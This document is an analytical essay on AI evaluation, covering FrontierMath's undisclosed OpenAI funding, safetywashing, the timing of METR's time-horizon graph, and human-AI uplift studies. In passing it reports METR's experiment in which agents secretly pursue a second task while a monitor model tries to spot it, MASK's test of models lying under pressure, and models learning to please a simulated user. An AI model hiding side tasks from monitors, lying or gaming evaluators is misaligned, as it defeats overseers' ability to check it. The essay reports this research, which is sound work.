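defun (2024) pointed out in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that two of the resulting grants went to researchers who also build agents. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software-engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, one of SWE-bench's creators, who described his goal as building intelligent agents. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based office work led by Graham Neubig, who had co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind the open-source software agent OpenDevin.

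The foundation had ruled out projects to build more capable agents. But Max Nadeau, who presented the calls for proposals in a webinar, acknowledged that people who create a benchmark often have to build a good agent to show what existing models can do. He expected most of the effort to go into measurement. The grants could have sped up agent development through the benchmarks or by supporting the researchers' other work. Finding out whether they did would require comparing what the two groups built with what they would have built anyway, and defun does not make that comparison in the post.

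It is easier to argue that SWE-bench contributed to progress than that METR's graph did, because SWE-bench gave developers a public score, a leaderboard and 19,000 training tasks. Charlie Steiner had this kind of use in mind when he asked in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain* who was supposed to benefit from such benchmarks. He thought a test of machine-learning research was clearly valuable to someone building an AI to do that research, since it would show where to improve.

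### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, had a more serious conflict of interest. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. The best models solved less than 2% of them. Epoch did not disclose in its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark until OpenAI announced on 20 December that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained that mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role.

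Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more transparent. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but Epoch held back a separate set for independent checks. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

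That agreement, as he described it, covered training. A company that never trains on the problems can still use them to compare versions of a model or decide which methods to pursue, which can also inflate its score. The withheld set was meant to detect this inflation by testing whether a model does worse on problems whose answers the company has not seen. With 50 problems and a true success rate of 25%, however, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, so only a large difference would show.

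When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a stronger harness or a different selection of problems in its test. The version OpenAI released also differed from the one it tested in December. Epoch's result therefore does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

The FrontierMath dispute is the clearest documented example of a developer paying an outside evaluator to build a test of capabilities and then using it to advertise a model. OpenAI got hundreds of difficult problems with checked answers, which would help anyone developing a reasoning model. There is no public evidence of how much OpenAI used them in development. Epoch presented FrontierMath as a measure of mathematical ability, so the dispute is weak evidence about whether safety grants speed AI up.

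### When a safety score measures capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), a paper by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and other institutions, examined a related problem, safety tests that mainly measure general ability. The researchers collected the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of capabilities such as knowledge and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's results into one capability score, the weighted sum that best accounts for the differences between models. This score accounted for about three-quarters of those differences.

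They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. If more capable models nearly always get better safety results, a company can improve its safety results just by building a more capable model. The paper's term for presenting such gains as progress on safety is "safetywashing".

Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgments. But more capable models tended to look less safe on tests of hazardous knowledge and on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful behaviour in text-based games. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report how strongly a new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and design benchmarks whose scores do not rise simply because models become more capable.

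A benchmark with a high correlation may still be relevant to safety, since a model that understands a question better may be less likely to mislead people. But a rising score is weak evidence that safety research is succeeding, because the score would probably have risen without that research. The sample included only models from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed.

Some of the same researchers followed their own advice in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. It establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Chan and colleagues similarly propose that companies separately track how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. They warn that safety research may be harder to accelerate because its results are harder to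 measure.

The charge of safetywashing does not fit the time horizon well, because METR never presents a longer horizon as a sign of a safer model and treats it as a reason for concern. But a more capable model still gets a higher number, which a company can use in its advertising. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* favors evaluations based on a view of how AI should develop, and gives METR's monitorability work as an example. A company that tried to raise its score on a test of whether people can monitor an agent's reasoning would be trying to make that reasoning easier to monitor, which is what METR wants.

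METR has moved some of its effort in that direction. In its progress report for winter 2025–26, METR described an experiment in which it gave agents a second task to carry out alongside an ordinary one, while another model reviewed their actions and tried to spot the second task. It was also exploring ways to measure whether agents are likely to take catastrophic actions, rather than whether they could, and was still working on longer tasks for the time horizon.

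### The order of events

If METR's graph made AI progress faster, the increase should have come after people saw the graph.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Start of the faster rise in Epoch's index |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases its first reasoning model, o1-preview |
| December 2024 | METR's Ben West draws the first version of the graph |
| March 2025 | METR publishes the graph |
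| October 2025 | Start of the faster progress that METR later found at Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Sequoia advises founders to bet on long-horizon agents |

Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so the speedup began 11 months before METR published. The date is uncertain because it comes from fitting two straight lines to a small number of models. Rein calls fits like this "pretty sketchy" when there are only 10 or 15 data points. Even so, the date would have to be off by most of a year for the graph to have started the speedup. People in the industry could have seen METR's results before publication, but the first version of the graph dates from December 2024, eight months after the change.

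METR's own data points the same way. According to Rein, West's first version of the graph used only models from 2024 and already showed the horizon doubling every four months. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The pace was almost the same after 20 months of publicity as it was before anyone outside METR had seen the graph. This rules out a large speedup caused by the graph, unless its influence happened to offset a slowdown from some other cause.

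The strongest version of the critics' argument is that the graph may have prevented a slowdown. AI companies have kept up an exponential trend by spending more each year, and progress might have slowed if investors had lost confidence. The graph could have helped keep the money coming without making the curve any steeper. We would expect a steady doubling time whether the graph sustained progress or made no difference.

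Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make it harder to tell these apart. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, the training behind these models, drove the gains in coding and mathematics. Companies were already expanding it when METR published the graph, so coding ability would have risen quickly in 2025 even if nobody had seen METR's results. The later speed-up at Anthropic began after publication, but METR attributes most of it to AI helping with research.

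Spending also makes the graph's influence hard to isolate. Rein thinks that growth in money and computing power may explain the horizon's trend, and describes the trend as closer to an economic model than to an ordinary benchmark. The usual method, comparing periods with similar spending, would remove the effect a researcher was looking for, because attracting investment is the main way the graph might speed AI up. It would be more useful to compare investors who relied on the graph with those who did not, but their reasons for investing are mostly private.

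## Measures that would reward helping people

Some critics of METR's graph would like less publicity for what AI can do alone. Other researchers want a measure of how well people work with an AI system. A company would have to build a better assistant to score well on it. Several groups have now tried to measure this with real tasks and participants.

### Centaur evaluations

In chess, a centaur is a person who plays with a computer's help. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) uses the word for tests in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and get a joint score. The title refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine does well if it can pass for a human.

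One argument for such measures is that benchmarks direct research. Most benchmarks test whether a model can do a person's task alone, so researchers get better at building models that replace people. They have less reason to work on abilities that matter only when a model works with someone, such as asking a useful question or explaining an answer so that the user can check it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) adds that technologies that complement people's skills tend to raise wages and employment, while those that replace these skills can lower wages and widen inequality.

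The argument holds only if benchmarks influence AI companies independently of commercial incentives. Companies would still have commercial reasons to concentrate on coding, but a new benchmark could affect what kind of coding product they build.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains how to run a centaur evaluation. The organiser has to decide who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. The score depends on two inputs:

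Y = f(K, L)

Y is the team's performance, K is the computing budget and L is the person's time in minutes. Setting L to zero gives the score of the AI alone, and setting K to zero gives the score of the person alone. The team's score minus the person's score is the uplift from the AI. The lab also recommends reporting how much each extra minute of human time adds to the team's score.

The lab is still preparing its own evaluations, but *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test for programming. Its 45 problem templates leave out information or hide it in diagrams and old code, which makes them hard for an agent. The problems also involve so much routine work that a person would struggle to finish within an hour. Each of 45 participants attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot.

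| Who did the task | Attempts | Passed every test | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone (Claude Sonnet 4) | 450 | 0.7% | 0.2% to 1.9% |
| AI, with a researcher fixing only procedural failures | 450 | 2.9% | 1.7% to 4.9% |
| Person alone | 90 | 18.9% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| Person with AI | 90 | 31.1% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

People working with AI scored 12 points higher than people alone and 30 points higher than AI alone. The 30-point gap is weak evidence about programming in general, because Luo and colleagues accepted a template only if their baseline model passed at most 5% of its versions and no other leading model passed more than 10%. The 12-point gap is more informative. People solved 28 of 90 tasks with AI and 17 without it, and the gain was largest on the hard tasks, where they solved seven of 30 instead of two.

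About half the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested, so the AI contributed ideas too. But all the participants were students or recent graduates who already used coding agents regularly. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. They ran the test with models available in July 2025, and newer agents may solve many of the same tasks alone.

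### Sharing a task in Collaborative Gym

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) describes workspaces in which a person and an agent can edit a document or send messages without taking turns. The software notifies the agent whenever something changes. The three tasks are planning a trip, analysing a table of data and writing the section of a research paper that describes earlier studies. In each task, the person may know something the agent needs, such as what kind of holiday they would enjoy.

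Real users preferred the results of the best collaborative agents to those of agents that had worked alone for 86% of the travel plans, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the paper sections. They may have preferred the collaborative results partly because they had taken part in the work.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which a language model played the user and had hidden information about what the user wanted. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-4o delivered a travel plan 87% of the time, and the delivered plans had an average quality of 0.59 out of 1. Working with the simulated user, it delivered a plan only 75% of the time, because some teams ran out of steps, but the average quality of delivered plans rose to 0.64. If a missing plan counts as zero, the agent scored higher alone, 0.52 to 0.48. On data analysis, the same collaborative agent scored lower than the one working alone, even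 when only finished work counted.

Collaborative Gym also measures how the person and the agent work together. One measure scores how evenly they share the initiative, from 0 if one takes all of it to 1 for an even split. A 90/10 split scores 0.47, and GPT-4o's travel teams averaged 0.42. In the sessions with real users, the researchers found communication failures in 65% of cases, and the agent lost track of the situation in 40%. These were 2024 models, but a benchmark that tests agents alone would not have revealed either weakness.

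### How much involvement workers want

A person is meant to take part in every Collaborative Gym task. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale for rating how much people should do in each task.

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to do its best |
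| H3 | The agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

The right level depends on the task, as it does in the scales that treat autonomy as a design choice, and a higher level is not meant to be better.

Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts rated what agents could do. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers leaned towards wanting an agent to take over completely, most often to free up time for more valuable work. In 47 of the occupations, the most common choice was an equal partnership between worker and agent. Workers generally preferred more human involvement, which Shao and colleagues think could cause friction as agents become more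 capable.

To compare what workers want with what companies build, Shao and colleagues also matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products address. In 41% of the matches, the workers surveyed had little desire for automation. Experts thought agents could already do some of these tasks, and others were beyond current agents.

The ratings are imprecise. Workers gave their preferred level by answering how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so an answer of H4 may mean that the worker doubts the AI's ability rather than wants to stay involved. If so, preferences would change as people saw better agents. The experts also did not agree closely on the feasible level, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

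A company could use the scale to choose which tasks to automate and which to support, but the scale does not show whether an agent does either well.

### When the better solo agent is the worse assistant

Suppose a programmer has a list of repairs that each take an hour by hand. Agent A completes 60% of them alone, but its changes are long and hard to check, and its failed attempts are useless. Agent B completes 45% alone, but it asks a question when the request is unclear, writes short changes, and explains where it got stuck, so the programmer can finish a failed repair in half an hour.

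| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs completed alone | 60% | 45% |
| Programmer's time for questions and checking | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Extra time when the agent fails | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Average time per repair | 49 minutes | 31.5 minutes |
| Repairs finished in eight hours | 9.8 | 15.2 |

In an example with invented numbers, a programmer would finish eight repairs without an agent. Agent A scores 15 points higher than agent B on a benchmark of unaided work, but B makes the programmer about 90% faster and A only about 20% faster. If nothing else about A changed, it would have to complete 89% of the repairs alone to match B. The example assumes that the programmer catches every failure.

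*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found a difference of this kind. On seven work tasks, each model either did the job itself or wrote advice for a weaker model that then did it, and a panel of AI judges compared the results. The model that was best at doing the job was beaten as an adviser on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did best with no advice, and only one model's advice was better than none on average. The advice went to another AI model, however, whereas a person might ignore bad advice or ask for better.

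Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that making an AI system as accurate as possible can reduce a team's performance, because people find it hard to predict when a complex model will be wrong. One Useful Thing, a newsletter by a co-author of an experiment with management consultants, reports that consultants got a problem right 84% of the time without AI and only 60% to 70% with it. The researchers deliberately chose a problem on which the AI would give a wrong but convincing answer, so the result shows that assistance can do harm, but not how often it does.

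### Measuring uplift in real work

METR has also tested whether AI speeds up programmers on their own projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects where they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. On those tasks, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

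The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI than without it. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

The choice of task may partly explain why other studies are more favourable. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial of GitHub Copilot in which programmers had to write a small web server as quickly as possible. That task was short and had no existing code to learn, while METR's developers already knew their large projects well and had less to gain from help. Luo and colleagues report that many studies find gains of 15% to 30% and a few find losses, and they attribute the disagreement to the lack of a standard test.

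METR's newer data, published in February 2026, suggested that more recent models do speed developers up materially. But METR found that the trial had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it by hand. For example, AI might make four of a developer's ten one-hour tasks three times as fast and the other six 10% faster. Her speedup over all ten is 47%, but if she keeps the first four out of the trial, METR measures 10%.

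Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If a developer works on three tasks at once and finishes them in the hour that one used to take, each task still takes an hour. A trial that times tasks separately would show no improvement, although the developer's output has tripled.

In May 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers instead. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of this effect, and the developers' mistaken estimates in 2025 are a reason to doubt any self-reported gain. Staff surveys are still attractive because they are among the easiest to run of the measures Chan and colleagues propose for AI research. Randomised comparisons take much more effort.

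Another METR note from May 2026 separates uplift on people's old tasks, uplift on their new tasks, and uplift in the value of their work. These can differ greatly because people change which tasks they do once AI makes some of them quick.

Suppose a designer used to spend 36 hours a week advising clients and four hours making four prototypes. AI lets her make prototypes ten times faster but doesn't speed up the advice. Her old week's work would now take 36.4 hours, an uplift of 1.1 times. But she now spends 20 hours on advice and 20 making 200 prototypes. Without AI that work would take 220 hours, so the uplift on her new tasks is 5.5 times. Clients pay $100 for an hour of advice. They used to pay $100 for a prototype, but they pay only $4,000 for all 200 because most add little. Her weekly income rises from $4,000 to $6,000, or 1.5 times.

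All three figures are correct, and a company could advertise the highest one. The same problem may explain part of the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, since they may have been thinking of work they would never have attempted without AI.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Companies can also measure how people supervise agents in ordinary use. In a 2026 study of agent autonomy, which the weblog Ftrain quotes, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn. A turn can end because the agent finishes, stops to ask for feedback or is interrupted by the user. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and the median was much shorter.

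Anthropic warns against comparing this directly with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure counts human working time and comes from tests in which nobody interrupts and nothing is at stake. A 42-minute turn could cover several hours of human work.

Turn length would make a poor target if the aim is to help people. Anthropic could raise it by training the agent to ask fewer questions, and it would also rise if users stopped paying attention. A short turn may mean that the user had to step in to fix a problem, or that the agent sensibly checked before deleting something. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would need to know whether the interruptions improved the result.

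Chan and colleagues suggest thinking about supervision in terms of the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company could start by recording how researchers spend their time, which important decisions involve AI, and what its agents have permission to do. Judging whether human checks caught errors would take the most effort but give the most direct evidence. OpenAI's figure for how often people stepped in to help its agents does not show how many errors those people missed.

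### Cost, noise and slow results

A company can run an automatic benchmark on every new version of a model, but testing people is much slower and more expensive. Suppose a new model would raise the success rate of CentaurEval's participants from 31% to 36%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, the company would need about 1,400 attempts with each model. At up to an hour per attempt, and at the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its workers, this could cost $140,000 to $280,000. Having the same people use both models would reduce the number of attempts needed.

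People also differ in how they work with AI, which makes these measures noisier. In research described in Fortune (2026), 60% of participants worked with AI continuously on every part of the job, while 14% used it for selected parts and kept control of the rest. A model that suits one group may frustrate the other. Kulveit and colleagues consider people's skill at using AI an especially important source of error and think researchers should learn to measure it first.

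The hardest problem may be that trials with people are slow. The developers in METR's trial used AI tools from the first half of 2025, and by February 2026 newer models had apparently reversed the result. A trial of human teams can guide a company's general direction, but it can't supply the thousands of quick rewards that reinforcement learning needs.

Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Companies would use ordinary solo benchmarks for basic screening, simulated people during product development, and real participants shortly before release. The researchers acknowledge that simulated people do not reproduce the tiredness, biases and variety of real ones. There is also a Goodhart problem, because a simulated user with an automatic score is a training environment, and a model could learn to please the simulation without becoming more helpful. The company would need real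 participants to detect this.

Large AI companies have the cheaper option of giving different models to different groups of customers and comparing the results, which the Stanford lab also recommends. With millions of users, the noise would matter much less. But outsiders could not check the figures, and the company would have to measure whether customers' work improved, not just whether they used the product more.

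### Gaming uplift

Uplift is people's score with AI minus their score without it, so a company can raise uplift by lowering the second score. It could recruit beginners, choose tasks in an unfamiliar programming language or set a tight time limit. CentaurEval openly includes routine work and unfamiliar methods to make working alone inefficient. That is reasonable in a study of collaboration, but a company could do the same to advertise its product.

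The baseline can also fall because people lose skills. One Useful Thing describes an experiment in which recruiters who had a high-quality AI system became careless and less skilled in their own judgment. If programmers forgot how to work without an agent, the measured uplift would rise even if the agent and their output with it stayed the same.

The benchmark that Kulveit and colleagues propose would help to detect this. It would use real software issues and four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and a person and an AI taking turns. Participants would also solve separate problems without AI before and after working with it. The researchers would record how many issues people resolved and whether they were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. An agent that made people faster but less able to work alone would score badly on part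 of this test.

A company could still choose which results to publish. Reporting all the results together, with the tasks and participants fixed in advance by someone else, would make that harder.

### Would uplift favour autonomy anyway?

According to *Nothing to Check*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that software is in its "centaur phase" and that this "may be very brief". In chess, computers eventually became so strong that a human partner added little. If the same happens in programming, the agent that gives people the most uplift will be one that can do the work with little human help.

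In the repair example, if Agent A completed every task correctly, the programmer would need only 25 minutes to check each one, less time than with Agent B. If A were so reliable that the programmer could skip the checking, the programmer's time would fall to zero and the measured speed-up would have no limit. A measure based only on time saved therefore ultimately rewards removing the person. A measure that rewards a high contribution from each minute of human time would create the opposite problem, because a company could do better on it by building a worse agent. In CentaurEval, people added 30 points to the AI's score because the AI could do almost nothing alone.

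Zencoder, which sells coding agents, scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, which was briefly the best result. It then stepped back from automatic benchmarks because few customers ran agents without supervision. It thought the best agent was the one that understood instructions and worked closely with the user. By 2026 it had decided that faster progress had made tests of unaided work relevant again.

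Some kinds of help would remain valuable no matter how capable agents became. A travel planner still has to find out what the traveller wants, and Collaborative Gym's users clearly preferred plans they had helped to make. A person may also want to learn from the work or stay responsible for a decision. Kulveit and colleagues include learning and a sense of control among their proposed measures. An agent that did the whole job alone would do poorly on both, even if its work were perfect. But learning and a sense of control are harder to measure than time, and a customer who only wants the result has no reason to pay for them.

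### What companies publish

None of the model launches in the earlier cases led with a score for people working with AI. Cognition came close in 2024 with a side experiment in which Devin could see the tests, but its headline gave the lower score Devin got working alone.

Companies do publish some figures about collaboration elsewhere. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the Anthropic Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, uses an automatic classifier that labels 52% of tasks as helping people rather than replacing their part in the work, up from 47% in 2025. This share doesn't measure whether people do better work with Claude. OpenAI's survey of 28 researchers is closer to a measure of uplift, but it recorded their preferences, not their output.

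Uplift, or how much AI helps people, has its most formal role in safety policies, as in OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon also evaluate a person and an AI working together. In both cases, companies measure this help because it could be dangerous, and a higher result calls for stronger safeguards.
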